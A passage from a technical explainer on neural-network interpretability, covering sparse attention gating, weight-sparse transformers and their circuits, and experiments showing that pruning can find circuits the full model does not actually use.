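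The same dot product sets both the gate and the attention weight, but the gate responds much more sharply. In GPT-2, $d$ is 64, so the attention formula divides each dot product by 8. If two tokens have dot products of 8 and −8, ordinary attention gives the first only 7.4 times as much weight as the second, but the first token's gate opens in 99.97% of draws and the second's in 0.03%. Because the dot products depend on the text, a head can open different edges on every input, so a model with 0.22% of its attention edges open doesn't use a fixed set of edges.

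The penalty is the expected number of open gates, which is the sum of their probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}|A| = \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i^\top k_j).$$

For example, three edges with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 count as 1.5 edges. As with the learned node masks described earlier, each gate is always fully open or fully closed when the model runs, and the algorithm uses a smooth approximation only to compute gradients.

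Edge Pruning, described earlier, sets a target sparsity and then makes the output as faithful as it can. Draye and colleagues do the reverse. They set the highest acceptable cross-entropy, $\tau$, and close as many gates as they can without exceeding it. Training solves

$$\max_{\lambda > 0}\ \min_{\theta}\ \Big[\sum_l \mathbb{E}|A_l| + \lambda\,(\text{CE} - \tau)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $l$ runs over the layers. The algorithm alternates between lowering this quantity by changing the weights and raising it by changing $\lambda$. If the cross-entropy is above $\tau$, $\lambda$ grows and accurate prediction counts for more. If it is below $\tau$, $\lambda$ shrinks and closing gates counts for more. When the loss of one model jumped after about 100,000 steps, the pressure to close gates fell automatically until the model had recovered.

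Draye and colleagues also penalise KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which keeps the outputs similar but may not preserve the routes that information takes through the network.

### How sparse the retrained models are

The team retrained all of GPT-2's weights for 1.2 million steps. For OLMo-7B they trained small matrices added to the existing weights, a cheaper technique called LoRA, for 400,000 steps. The results were:

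| Model | Cross-entropy before | Target | Cross-entropy after | Open attention edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The paper's abstract says the sparse models retain the original pretraining loss, although perplexity rose slightly, by about 5% for OLMo on the revised figures. (The first version of the paper gave OLMo's original loss as 2.25.) Sparsity may raise perplexity by more than this comparison shows, because the original GPT-2 did not receive the additional training, which might have improved a dense model too.

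In a fairer comparison, Draye and colleagues trained dense and sparse versions of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, on the same 5 billion tokens of long documents. The sparse version kept about 0.4% of its attention edges open and had a similar cross-entropy to the dense version. On two tests of finding a fact hidden in a long text, the sparse version scored 91.9% and 92.2%, while the dense version scored 91.8% and 92.5%. They call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that the method doesn't simply remove the model's ability to read from distant tokens.

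### Smaller circuits in the retrained models

The original GPT-2 needed 61 heads for the copying prompt, but nine are enough in the retrained model. Each of the nine reads from one earlier position at a fixed distance. Induction heads, a well-studied type of copying head, continue a repeated sequence in the same way.

On other tasks, such as indirect object identification and choosing a later end year, the retrained models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention edges. Part of the reduction in edges follows directly from the training, since a circuit can't use a closed edge. The reduction in heads is more informative because the penalty doesn't count heads.

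Both reductions also depend on how Draye and colleagues searched for the circuits. They ablated one component at a time, ranked the components by the effect, and kept as many from the top as they needed. This works poorly when components back each other up, as the two copying heads discussed earlier do. Ablating either head alone has little effect, so both rank low and the circuit has to grow until it includes one of them. A search that chooses components jointly might find a smaller circuit in the original GPT-2. The ratios therefore partly measure how much easier the retrained model is to search. That ease is useful, but it doesn't show that the retrained model's algorithm is 97 times simpler.

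The retrained GPT-2 is also easier to trace at the level of features, which are patterns of activation that often correspond to recognisable concepts. For each version of GPT-2, Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that approximates the MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. They measured which attention edges carry the influence of one feature on another. To account for 90% of this influence, they needed 16.1 times fewer attention edges and 3.4 times fewer heads in the retrained model.

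For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features connected with "large" directly raise the score of "small". In the retrained model, five attention edges in late layers carry 80% of this influence, all from the position of "large" to the last position. In the original model, the same share is spread over more than forty heads. The researchers could also examine why the heads in the retrained model attend to "large". The keys respond to features for both "opposite" and "large", so this attention depends partly on the instruction to reverse the word.

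### What a closed gate still lets through

The denominator in the formula for the head's output sums over all positions, including those with closed gates. The paper's implementation appendix confirms the order of operations by describing the method as standard attention with one additional multiplication by the gates. A closed gate therefore stops the value vector $v_j$, but the key $k_j$ still affects how much weight the head gives to positions with open gates.

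Suppose a GPT-2 head has one open edge with a dot product of 16 and 20 closed edges with dot products of −8. The open edge's attention weight is

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + 20\,e^{-1}} \approx 0.50.$$

If the text changes so that the closed edges have dot products of −24, the weight rises to $e^{2}/(e^{2} + 20e^{-3}) \approx 0.88$. The same gates are open and the same value vector passes through, but the 20 tokens behind the closed gates have made the signal 76% stronger.

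Through this channel, all the closed edges into one position can together change only a single number, the scale of what the head reads there, whereas an open edge carries a whole vector. But a single number can matter, as in the bracket-counting circuit described below, which stores the depth of a nested list in the strength of one signal and computes that strength by averaging over the text. An analyst who looked only at the open edges in the retrained GPT-2 could miss such a mechanism. One could test for it by fixing each open edge's weight at its usual value and checking whether the model's predictions get worse.

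### Is most attention redundant?

Draye and colleagues conclude from the few remaining edges that much of the computation in attention is redundant. Barez and colleagues, whose survey Draye co-wrote, similarly suggest that many attention patterns "may be redundant noise". The experiment doesn't establish this for the original models, because retraining changed their weights. It shows that retraining GPT-2 can produce a sparse solution, but the original GPT-2 may still rely on many of the edges that the retrained model lacks.

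In a toy experiment in the same paper, Draye and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch to add two-digit numbers, and penalised open edges in only one of them. Both learned to add correctly. In the sparse model, information flows to each digit of the answer first from the digits being added, and in the next layer from the carry if there is one. The dense model, trained without the penalty, spreads information about every digit over all the positions. The sparse model's edges therefore don't show how information flows in the dense model, even though the two models give the same answers.

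Draye and colleagues also compared the retrained GPT-2 with the original. On two tasks, the most important heads in the two models overlapped by about 40–50%. The paper doesn't give the overlap expected by chance, which depends on how many heads were chosen. Two random sets of 14 heads out of 144 would overlap by about 10%, and two random sets of 61 by about 42%. For each head, they also compared the retrained model's open attention edges with an equal number of the original's highest-weighted edges. These overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads.

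So the retrained model has kept traces of the original's attention, but most of its open edges are not the ones the original weighted most heavily. Draye and colleagues write that retraining reorganises the computation and doesn't just remove unimportant edges. This fits the results better than their claim about redundancy does.

One could test whether the original GPT-2's edges are redundant by recording which edges the retrained model opens on each text and closing all the others in the original, without changing its weights. If the cross-entropy stayed near 3.48, the closed edges would be redundant in the original. The small overlap suggests that the cross-entropy would rise considerably, although a large attention weight doesn't always mean a large effect on the output.

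Some of the lost edges probably carried little information. Heads in the original GPT-2 direct much of their attention to the first token of the text, particularly in the later layers. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to copy puts the weight where it has little effect. A head with gates can close its gates instead, and in the retrained model attention to the first token falls to about zero from the sixth layer on.

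### Training with nearly all weights at zero

Removing weights from a trained network doesn't by itself make its units easier to understand. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, pruned ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, and counted the hidden units that responded to a human-recognisable concept. The count stayed the same until they had removed more than 90% of the weights, and it fell only when accuracy began to fall. They saw this as good news because pruning didn't harm interpretability, but it didn't increase the count either. The count also doesn't measure how the units are connected.

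Gao and colleagues trained much sparser models, in which about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After every training step, their algorithm keeps the weights of largest magnitude in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The model starts dense, and the number of weights kept falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. Magnitude is a poor guide to which weights matter in a finished model, but here the rule applies during training, which can enlarge the weights the model needs. A weight set to zero can also become nonzero again, because the algorithm still computes its gradient.

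With so few weights, each neuron reads from and writes to only a few channels of the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many channels would quickly use up the available weights, which encourages the model to represent each concept in its own channel. Also, only about a quarter of the activations at each node location can be nonzero.

One component, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, remains dense. It adds a fixed score to each possible next token, depending only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens often follow each other. The table can't solve a task in which the current token is the same whichever answer is right, so it can't replace the circuits for such tasks.

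Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar loss on general Python code. For each of their 20 tasks, they pruned both models with the learned node mask described earlier. The sparse model's circuits had roughly 16 times fewer edges at the same task loss, where an edge is a single nonzero weight between two kept nodes.

Some of this difference probably comes from how Gao and colleagues count edges. Suppose a circuit contains ten channels and ten neurons that read from them. In a dense model, this circuit has 100 edges, because every neuron has a weight for every channel. In a sparse model where each neuron reads from only two of the channels, it has 20. The pruning algorithm deletes nodes but not individual edges, so it can't remove unneeded weights between the dense model's remaining nodes. Gao and colleagues agree that pruning edges directly would be better, and doing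 so might narrow the gap.

Sparsity also makes the models less capable. With the total number of parameters fixed, having fewer nonzero weights leads to smaller circuits but a higher loss on Python code. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights reduces both circuit size and loss. Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale these models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

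### Closing a string

The clearest circuit closes a piece of quoted text in Python. If the text opened with a double quotation mark, the model has to close it with a double one, and likewise for a single one. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. The embedding of the opening token, a bracket followed by a quotation mark, writes to residual channels that differ between the two kinds of mark.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read these channels. One writes a signal that is positive for either mark, a "quote detector". The other writes a signal that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, a "quote type classifier".
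3. A head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The last token's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to wherever the detector is active.
4. The head copies the classifier's sign to the last position, where it raises the score of the matching closing mark.

We can write the last two steps as a formula. If $d_j$ is the detector at position $j$, $t_j$ the classifier, and $c$ the constant query, the head's output is

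$$o = \sum_j \frac{e^{c\,d_j}}{\sum_m e^{c\,d_m}}\; t_j.$$

Suppose the text has 20 tokens and $c\,d_j$ is 6 at the opening mark and 0 elsewhere. The opening mark then gets $e^6/(e^6 + 19) \approx 95\%$ of the attention, so the output nearly equals the classifier's value there, and its sign determines the answer.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary of this work for a wider audience, describes these connections as both sufficient and necessary. The sparse weights also let a researcher inspect each connection the circuit leaves out. The two neurons and the head's channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them, which leaves 32 to inspect. This would be impractical in a dense model, where each neuron alone would have thousands of edges.

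Other circuits are more complex. In the one that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, the head channels have 100 edges to the rest of the model, and Gao and colleagues think the circuit might be difficult to understand without examples of the task.

### Counting brackets, and predicting mistakes

In another task, the model has to close a Python list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. Gao and colleagues describe the circuit in three stages. First, each opening bracket activates a detector. Next, a head in layer 2 averages the detector's activation over all the tokens so far and writes the result to a residual channel as a measure of depth. The head computes an average because its query is nearly zero, so it attends to every position about equally. Finally, a head in layer 4 produces a signal for two closing brackets only if the measure exceeds a threshold.

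If there are $b$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens, the model's measure of depth is proportional to $b/n$, which implies two kinds of mistake. Suppose the model closes a list with two brackets when $b/n$ exceeds 0.07, and with one otherwise. After 20 tokens, $b/n$ is 0.05 for a flat list with one opening bracket and 0.10 for a nested list with two, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list is 40 tokens long, $b/n$ falls to 0.05 and the model would wrongly close it with one bracket. If a comment before the flat list contains an unmatched opening bracket, $b/n$ rises to 0.10 and the model would wrongly close the list with two.

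Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions. A comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and long nested lists made it use only one. The errors on long lists varied with the strength of the depth channel. These errors occurred in the unpruned model, so they are better evidence than a pruning score that the intact model relies on the averaging. An accurate count of unclosed brackets would not depend on the length of the list.

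Dense models of similar ability also made more mistakes on long nested lists. This suggests that they may average too, but it is weaker evidence because they could fail for other reasons. Long nested lists may be rare in the training data, or a head may fail to attend to a distant bracket. Testing whether dense models average would require finding the depth signal in one and checking whether its strength predicts the errors.

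The circuit also needed more manual work than the one for quotation marks, with some redundant components removed by hand and others rescaled to compensate. The six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the components left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues say they are "reasonably confident" in the three stages, but the replication discussed above raises doubts about how well such pruned circuits describe even the sparse models they come from.

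### What single weights do on all text

A weight in the circuit for one task may also serve other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has an understandable role across all the text a model was trained for. To test an MLP weight, they set only that weight to zero, found the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most, and showed these places to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions that might describe them. For example, a function might return "true" whenever the current token is "import" or "from".

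To test a function $f$, the procedure removes the weight everywhere except where $f$ is true, and then everywhere except where $f$ is false. If $\text{CE}_0$ is the original cross-entropy, $\Delta$ the increase from removing the weight everywhere, and $\text{CE}_f$ and $\text{CE}_{\neg f}$ the results of the two partial removals, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\neg f} - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta}.$$

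A good description has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose removing a weight raises the cross-entropy from 2.3400 to 2.3420. If keeping the weight only where $f$ is true gives 2.3402, the recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where $f$ is false gives 2.3419, the inverse is 0.05. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which is 0.9 here. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75. The function must also be true at no more than half of the positions, because a function that is always true would get a perfect score without describing anything.

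Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested four models. They scored each function on the text it came from, on new text, and on ten further samples of text, where the average score had to pass reliably:

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Weight-sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
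| Pythia-70m (dense), general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract states that 12–31% of a sparse model's weights have a short description of their purpose, but that range doesn't match any column of the results. A 2026 conference abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the column for new text. All these percentages are of nonzero weights only.

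The models' ranking matters more than the exact figures. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the sparse models always did better than the dense ones. The gap also widened under the strictest test, which suggests that many of the descriptions for dense models had only fitted coincidences in the text.

One of the weights that passed belongs to the circuit for closing quoted text and keeps the model from predicting a closing mark too early. When the functions could use only the current token, the best score was −0.98, since a quotation mark by itself doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. When they could also use up to eight earlier tokens, the best score rose to 0.83. Some weights that failed may therefore have a clear role that these functions can't express.

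Because the rest of the model stays intact, this test comes closer to measuring reliance than the sufficiency test used for circuits does. It shows where a connection matters on ordinary text, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that it doesn't show what the weight computes there. It also misses a weight if the rest of the model can compensate for its removal.

### Carrying findings over to a dense model

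Gao and colleagues tried to connect their sparse circuits to an existing dense model using "bridges". They trained a new sparse model alongside the dense one, with an encoder and a decoder before each attention layer and each MLP. The encoder $f_i$ maps the dense model's activations at that point to the sparse model's, and the decoder $g_i$ maps them back.

Besides predicting the next token, the sparse model and the bridges have to meet two requirements. The translated activations must be close to the real ones, and a run that switches from one model to the other partway must still give the dense model's predictions. If $h_i^{\text{d}}$ and $h_i^{\text{s}}$ are the dense and sparse activations at point $i$, $D_i$ and $S_i$ the remaining layers of each model, and $y^{\text{d}}$ the dense model's normal output, the penalty for the mixed runs is

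$$\sum_i \text{KL}\big(y^{\text{d}},\, S_i(f_i(h_i^{\text{d}}))\big) + \sum_i \text{KL}\big(y^{\text{d}},\, D_i(g_i(h_i^{\text{s}}))\big).$$

A four-layer transformer has four attention layers and four MLP layers, and choosing the dense or sparse version of each gives 256 possible mixtures. Training covers only the mixtures that switch once between dense and sparse layers.

Gao and colleagues then used the bridges to edit a four-layer dense model. In a sparse model bridged to it, they found a channel that distinguished single from double quotation marks. They took text that opened with a double mark, calculated how the channel would change if the mark were single, and used the bridge to translate this change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. They also edited a channel that indicates whether a line of code should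 end in a colon, which moved the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, but less strongly.

The edits show that directions in the dense model's activations affect its answers as the sparse circuit predicts, but not that the dense model uses the same connections. A bridge compares the models only between layers, so the sparse model might compute the type of quotation mark with two neurons while the dense model uses thirty, and the translated activations could still match. An edit can also change the output through a direction that the dense model hardly uses on ordinary text. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary and say only that they are consistent with editing the intended feature.

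Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect to train one as capable as the best dense models. They suggest instead bridging a sparse model to a large dense one on a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal.

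## Can pruning find a route that the full model does not use?

It can, and a network with three hidden units is enough to show how. The input $x$ is either +1 or −1, and the task is to output a number with the same sign. Each hidden unit copies the input, so $h_0 = h_1 = h_2 = x$, and the output is

$$y = h_0 + 3h_1 - 3h_2 = x.$$

Suppose we prune this network by setting units to zero. If both inputs are equally common, every unit's average is also zero, so mean ablation gives the same results:

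| Units kept | Output | Correct sign |
|---|---|---|
| All three | $x$ | Always |
| Only $h_0$ | $x$ | Always |
| Only $h_1$ | $3x$ | Always |
| Only $h_2$ | $-3x$ | Never |
| $h_0$ and $h_1$ | $4x$ | Always |
| $h_0$ and $h_2$ | $-2x$ | Never |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | $0$ | No answer |

The unit $h_1$ passes the usual tests for sufficiency and necessity. It gives the right sign every time when it is the only unit left, and removing it from the full network makes every answer wrong. But in the intact network, $h_2$ always subtracts exactly what $h_1$ adds, so removing both leaves the output unchanged.

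All three units have the same value, so we could equally say that $h_2$ cancels $h_0$ and two thirds of $h_1$'s contribution. But any explanation that includes only $h_1$ is wrong about the intact network, because it omits $h_2$, which reduces the output from $4x$ to $x$.

The unit a search picks depends on its objective. Let $y$ be the logit of the answer +1 minus the logit of −1. The full network and $h_0$ alone then both give the right answer a probability of 73%, while $h_1$ alone gives it 95%. A search for the single unit that minimizes task loss picks $h_1$, which has a loss of 0.05, compared with 0.31 for $h_0$. A search that minimizes KL divergence from the full network picks $h_0$, which has a divergence of 0, compared with 0.27 for $h_1$.

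On its own, the unit $h_2$ perfectly performs the opposite task, "give the opposite sign". Someone who pruned this network for that task would find a one-unit circuit for something the full network never does.

### Neurons that were inactive in the full network

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, looked for misleading circuits in VGG-16, an image-recognition network. They wanted to know which neurons are responsible for the network's response to one particular image. Earlier work had answered this by pruning, with an objective of the form

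$$\min_{m}\ L\big(\Phi(x),\ \Phi(x;\, m \odot a)\big) \quad \text{with at most } \kappa \text{ neurons kept.}$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the network's response to image $x$, $a$ is the list of its neurons' activations, and $m$ is a mask that multiplies each activation by 0 or 1. $L$ measures the difference between the two responses.

VGG-16's neurons are rectified, so each one outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Khakzar and colleagues call a neuron "dead" if its output is zero on a given image, though it may respond to other images. A dead neuron contributes nothing to the response on that image, because its output is already zero and setting it to zero changes nothing.

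Pruning can activate a neuron that outputs zero in the full network. Suppose the neuron receives 2 from one earlier neuron and −3 from another. The total is −1, so its output is zero. If we remove the neuron that sends −3, the total becomes 2, and the later neuron passes on a signal it did not send in the full network.

To see how far this could go, Khakzar and colleagues designed a deliberately perverse pruning algorithm:

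1. Estimate the effect of removing each neuron $j$ by $s_j = \left|a_j\, \partial\Phi/\partial a_j\right|$.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest score that isn't zero.
3. Recalculate the scores and repeat until few enough neurons are left.

This algorithm keeps dead neurons for as long as they stay dead, whereas a normal one would remove them first because their scores are zero. Some of the dead neurons become active as other neurons are removed. On 1,000 images, with 90% of the neurons removed, about 69% of the remaining neurons had been dead in the full network.

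Khakzar and colleagues also tested an earlier method, distillation guided routing, which gives each neuron an adjustable gate and penalises the sum of the gates. When all the gates started fully open, about 8% of the neurons kept had been dead. When the gates started at random values, the selected neurons differed much more from those that had been active. The 2018 study that introduced the method started with open gates without discussing the choice, and this starting point may explain why its results looked meaningful. In the appendix, Khakzar and colleagues repeated the test with 80% and 99% of the neurons removed, and every pruning method again kept some dead neurons.

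The 69% shows that the objective allows pruning to go wrong, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens, because the algorithm was designed to make it happen. The 8% is a better guide to practice, but it also comes from masks fitted to single images. Most circuit studies fit one mask to many prompts, which leaves less room to fit quirks of a single input.

### Choosing neurons by their contribution

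As an alternative, Khakzar and colleagues measure each neuron's contribution in the intact network and keep the neurons with the largest contributions. One version uses the same formula as step 1 of the perverse algorithm, but they calculate it once, before removing anything. A dead neuron has $a_j = 0$, so its score is zero and it can't be selected.

The other version estimates each neuron's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the effect of removing the neuron over all possible combinations of the other neurons in its layer. A layer with only 20 neurons has 524,288 such combinations, so the method approximates the average with integrated gradients, the technique that EAP-IG uses for edges.

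To compare the selections, Khakzar and colleagues restricted the network to the chosen neurons and generated an image that maximised its response. For a photograph of figs, with 98% of the neurons removed, both versions of their method produced recognisable figs. The pruning methods produced something like noise, except for distillation guided routing with open gates. For a photograph of a bird, the top neuron in the last convolutional layer responded to the bird's eye under their method, to feathers under routing with open gates, and to something unrelated under the other methods. These are individual examples, and Khakzar and colleagues warn that judging such results by eye can be unreliable.

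In a more systematic test, Khakzar and colleagues used the selected neurons to calculate which pixels mattered most, deleted those pixels, retrained the network, and measured how well it could still classify the images. Accuracy should fall if the deleted pixels mattered, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. On bird photographs, the area was 0.099 for their method, 0.242 for integrated gradients applied directly to the pixels, and 0.096 for GradCAM, an established method.

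This supports their maps of important pixels, but it doesn't compare their selections with pruned ones, which they left out because they thought deriving maps from them would be senseless. The test also doesn't show whether the selected neurons are sufficient to produce the response. When they calculate a map, they hold every neuron outside the selection at its normal value for that image, so the response stays the same whichever neurons they select.

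Measuring contributions in the intact network excludes neurons that do nothing there, but it doesn't solve the problem of cancellation. In the three-unit example, the contributions have sizes 1, 3 and 3, so $h_0$ ranks last. If we keep one unit, it will be $h_1$ or $h_2$.

An inactive neuron may also matter. Suppose a neuron responds to fur and lowers the score for "fig". On a photograph of figs it is inactive, which is part of the reason "fig" gets the highest score. Khakzar and colleagues treat a zero as the absence of a feature, so they give this neuron no credit. That is reasonable if we want to know which signals produced the response, but less so if we want to know what would have changed it.

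### Masks on networks with random weights

In both examples so far, the full network could already do the task. Pruning can also produce an ability that the full network lacks.

Work on this question grew out of the lottery-ticket procedure described earlier. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), which introduced the procedure, the surviving weights are trained a second time after the reset. Zhou, Lan and colleagues skipped that second round in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019). They applied the mask to the untrained network and measured its accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the masked network reached nearly 40%, compared with about 10% for guessing. It reached about 80% when they preferred weights that had also kept their original sign during training.

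These masks came from a trained copy of the network, so they carried over some of what it had learned. Zhou and colleagues then left out the trained copy and used gradient descent to learn the mask itself. The weights stayed at their random starting values throughout. In some runs they also multiplied each layer's weights by a common factor, to compensate for the weights removed. The best accuracies were:

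| Network and task | Mask from a trained copy | Learned mask | Learned mask, weights rescaled | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 79.3% | 95.3% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers, small photographs | 22.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| 4 convolutional layers, small photographs | 23.7% | 65.4% | 71.7% | 75.4% |
| 6 convolutional layers, small photographs | 24.0% | 65.3% | 76.3% | 78.3% |

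On digits, choosing among random weights worked as well as training them. On photographs, the same method came within two percentage points of ordinary training's accuracy in the deepest network. Both tasks have ten classes, so chance accuracy is 10%.

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) extended this to ImageNet, a much harder task with large photographs. Its algorithm, edge-popup, scores every weight and uses only the highest-scoring ones in each layer. It also updates the scores of unused weights, so a weight can return if it would have moved the next neuron's input in a helpful direction. The researchers applied it to Wide ResNet-50, setting each of the network's 69 million weights to a fixed size with a random sign. With 30% of the weights kept, the network classified 73.3% of images correctly. A trained ResNet-34, which has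 about as many weights as the masked network, also scored 73.3%. Training all the weights of Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%.

They explain this by the number of possible subnetworks. If each of $S$ subnetworks has a tiny probability $q$ of being good, the probability that none is good is roughly $(1-q)^S$. With $q$ at one in a million and ten million subnetworks, this is about 0.005%. The formula treats the subnetworks as independent, although they overlap heavily, so it gives an intuition rather than a proof.

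*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gives a proof for ReLU networks. For any target network with $l$ layers and suitably bounded weights, a wide enough random network with $2l$ layers contains, with high probability, a subnetwork whose output is within $\epsilon$ of the target's on every input of bounded size. The required width grows only polynomially with the size of the target and with $1/\epsilon$, and the subnetwork needs only a constant factor more weights than the target.

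The proof builds each target weight out of random ones. Suppose the target multiplies an input by 0.37. In the random network, a path through a hidden neuron multiplies the input by two random weights, one before the neuron and one after. A rectified neuron passes only positive signals, so we need one path for positive inputs and another for negative ones. The product of the two weights must be close to 0.37 in both paths, so the weights are both positive in the first path and both negative in the second. If all the weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, about one neuron in 200 gives a path of the first type with a product within 0.01 of 0.37, and about one in 200 gives a path of the second type. Among 1,000 neurons, we can expect about five of each. The mask keeps one of each and removes the rest.

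So a mask can create a capable network even when the weights hold no information about the task. Whether this is a concern when pruning a trained language model depends partly on how much information the mask can store. A mask on the digit network, which has 266,000 weights, can store up to 266,000 bits. A mask that keeps 30% of Wide ResNet-50's weights can store about 61 million bits, but one that keeps 400 of GPT-2's 32,491 edges can store only about 3,100. A mask of that size can add far less of a solution that wasn't already in the weights.

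Experiments also suggest that the search gets better results when it has more subnetworks to choose from. Ramanujan and colleagues got their best results when they kept 30–70% of a random network's weights, the range where the number of possible subnetworks is largest. Accuracy was poor when they kept very few. But with the number of kept weights fixed, a wider network gave better results because it contained more possible subnetworks. Large language models contain an enormous number of them.

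Malach and colleagues show that removing whole neurons from a random network with one hidden layer is much weaker than removing single weights. Removing neurons can achieve no more than training the last layer and leaving the first one random, which can't efficiently imitate even a single rectified neuron. Searching for a circuit made of whole components is therefore probably less likely to create a new solution than searching for a mask over individual weights, although the theorem covers only this simple architecture. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find the best mask, but a search such as *edge-popup* can find very good ones.

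Unlike a random network, a trained model can already do the task before pruning, so the mask doesn't have to create the ability. In an online discussion of pruned circuits, one reader compared the results on random networks to searching through many odd pieces of metal until one works as a screw. Finding one doesn't mean that we can't learn a real screw's purpose by studying it. This is a fair warning against dismissing every pruned circuit. But a search that can assemble a working route from random parts can also assemble a second route in a trained model, so the route it finds may not be the one the model uses.

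### A nonsense task in weight-sparse transformers

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026) replicated Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse experiments and tested whether pruning can find a route that a trained transformer does not use. jacob_drori did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, using two-layer models trained on two billion tokens of simple stories. As Gao and colleagues had reported, the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable.

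One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". The replication then changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Nothing in the stories would teach a model to do this. Yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the "correct" word. The real task needed about ten nodes for a similar loss.

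This case resembles $h_2$ in the three-unit example, but in a real language model. The model represents the gender of the name because it needs that to predict "he" or "she". The mask only has to connect this information to two other words, by keeping the nodes that happen to push the output in the right direction and removing those that push it the other way. The circuit therefore uses some information that the full model represents, but through a route to the output that only the pruned model uses.

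### Missing attention and changed roles

The circuits for real tasks also had problems. One circuit for choosing "he" or "she" used a single attention head to move information between positions. This head attends strongly from the last token to the name in the full model, but it attends equally to every token in the pruned model because the search removed all the nodes that compute its queries and keys.

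The circuit still works because the value nodes it keeps are active on names and close to zero elsewhere. Suppose a value node is 4 on the name and 0 on the other seven tokens. If the head puts 90% of its attention on the name, it writes 3.6 to the last position. If it attends equally to all eight tokens, it writes 0.5, which has the same sign and can be enlarged later by normalisation.

This circuit is a partly correct map of information flow. In both models, this head moves the name's gender from the name to the last position. But the circuit leaves out how the full model finds the name, so using it to predict the effect of disturbing the head's attention would give the wrong answer.

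The replication also compared the same nodes before and after pruning, and found three whose activity had changed:

- A node in the first layer was positive on male names in the full model and negative on female names in the pruned one.
- An output node of an attention head in the second layer showed the gender of the first name at the last token of the pruned model. In the full model, its value there didn't depend on the first name at all.
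- An output node of an MLP distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one.

The first change may be fairly harmless. If the node is close to zero on the other gender in each model, the two patterns differ only by a constant, and the node separates male from female names in the same direction in both models. The other two changes are more serious because the nodes have a role in the circuit that they can't have in the full model. An analyst who looked only at the pruned model would describe a "question detector" that doesn't exist in the full model.

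Khakzar and colleagues found neurons that were dead in the full network and became active after pruning. In the language model, the nodes were already active, but pruning changed what they responded to. Both changes occur because pruning removes some of a node's inputs. Counting dead neurons would miss the changes in the language model, so finding them means comparing what each node responds to in the full and pruned models.

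### One hundred searches

In the generalisation test described earlier, a circuit should choose the pronoun that matches the gender of the first name, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". On the sentences used for the search, it could also succeed with a shortcut, choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name.

The full model was right on 89% of sentences with names of different genders and 81% of sentences with names of the same gender. jacob_drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts and data orders, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of these circuits were wrong on nearly all the same-gender sentences, so they had followed the shortcut. The full model can't have relied on the shortcut alone, because it got most of those sentences right.

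The full model may still use the shortcut a little. Suppose the first name adds $a$ to the logit difference in favour of its own gender, and the second name adds $b$ in favour of the gender opposite to its own. The total is $a + b$ when the names differ in gender and $a - b$ when they match. If we treat the model's 89% and 81% as the probabilities on typical sentences, $a$ is about 1.8 and $b$ about 0.3. On this rough estimate, the full model relies mainly on the first name and slightly on the second.

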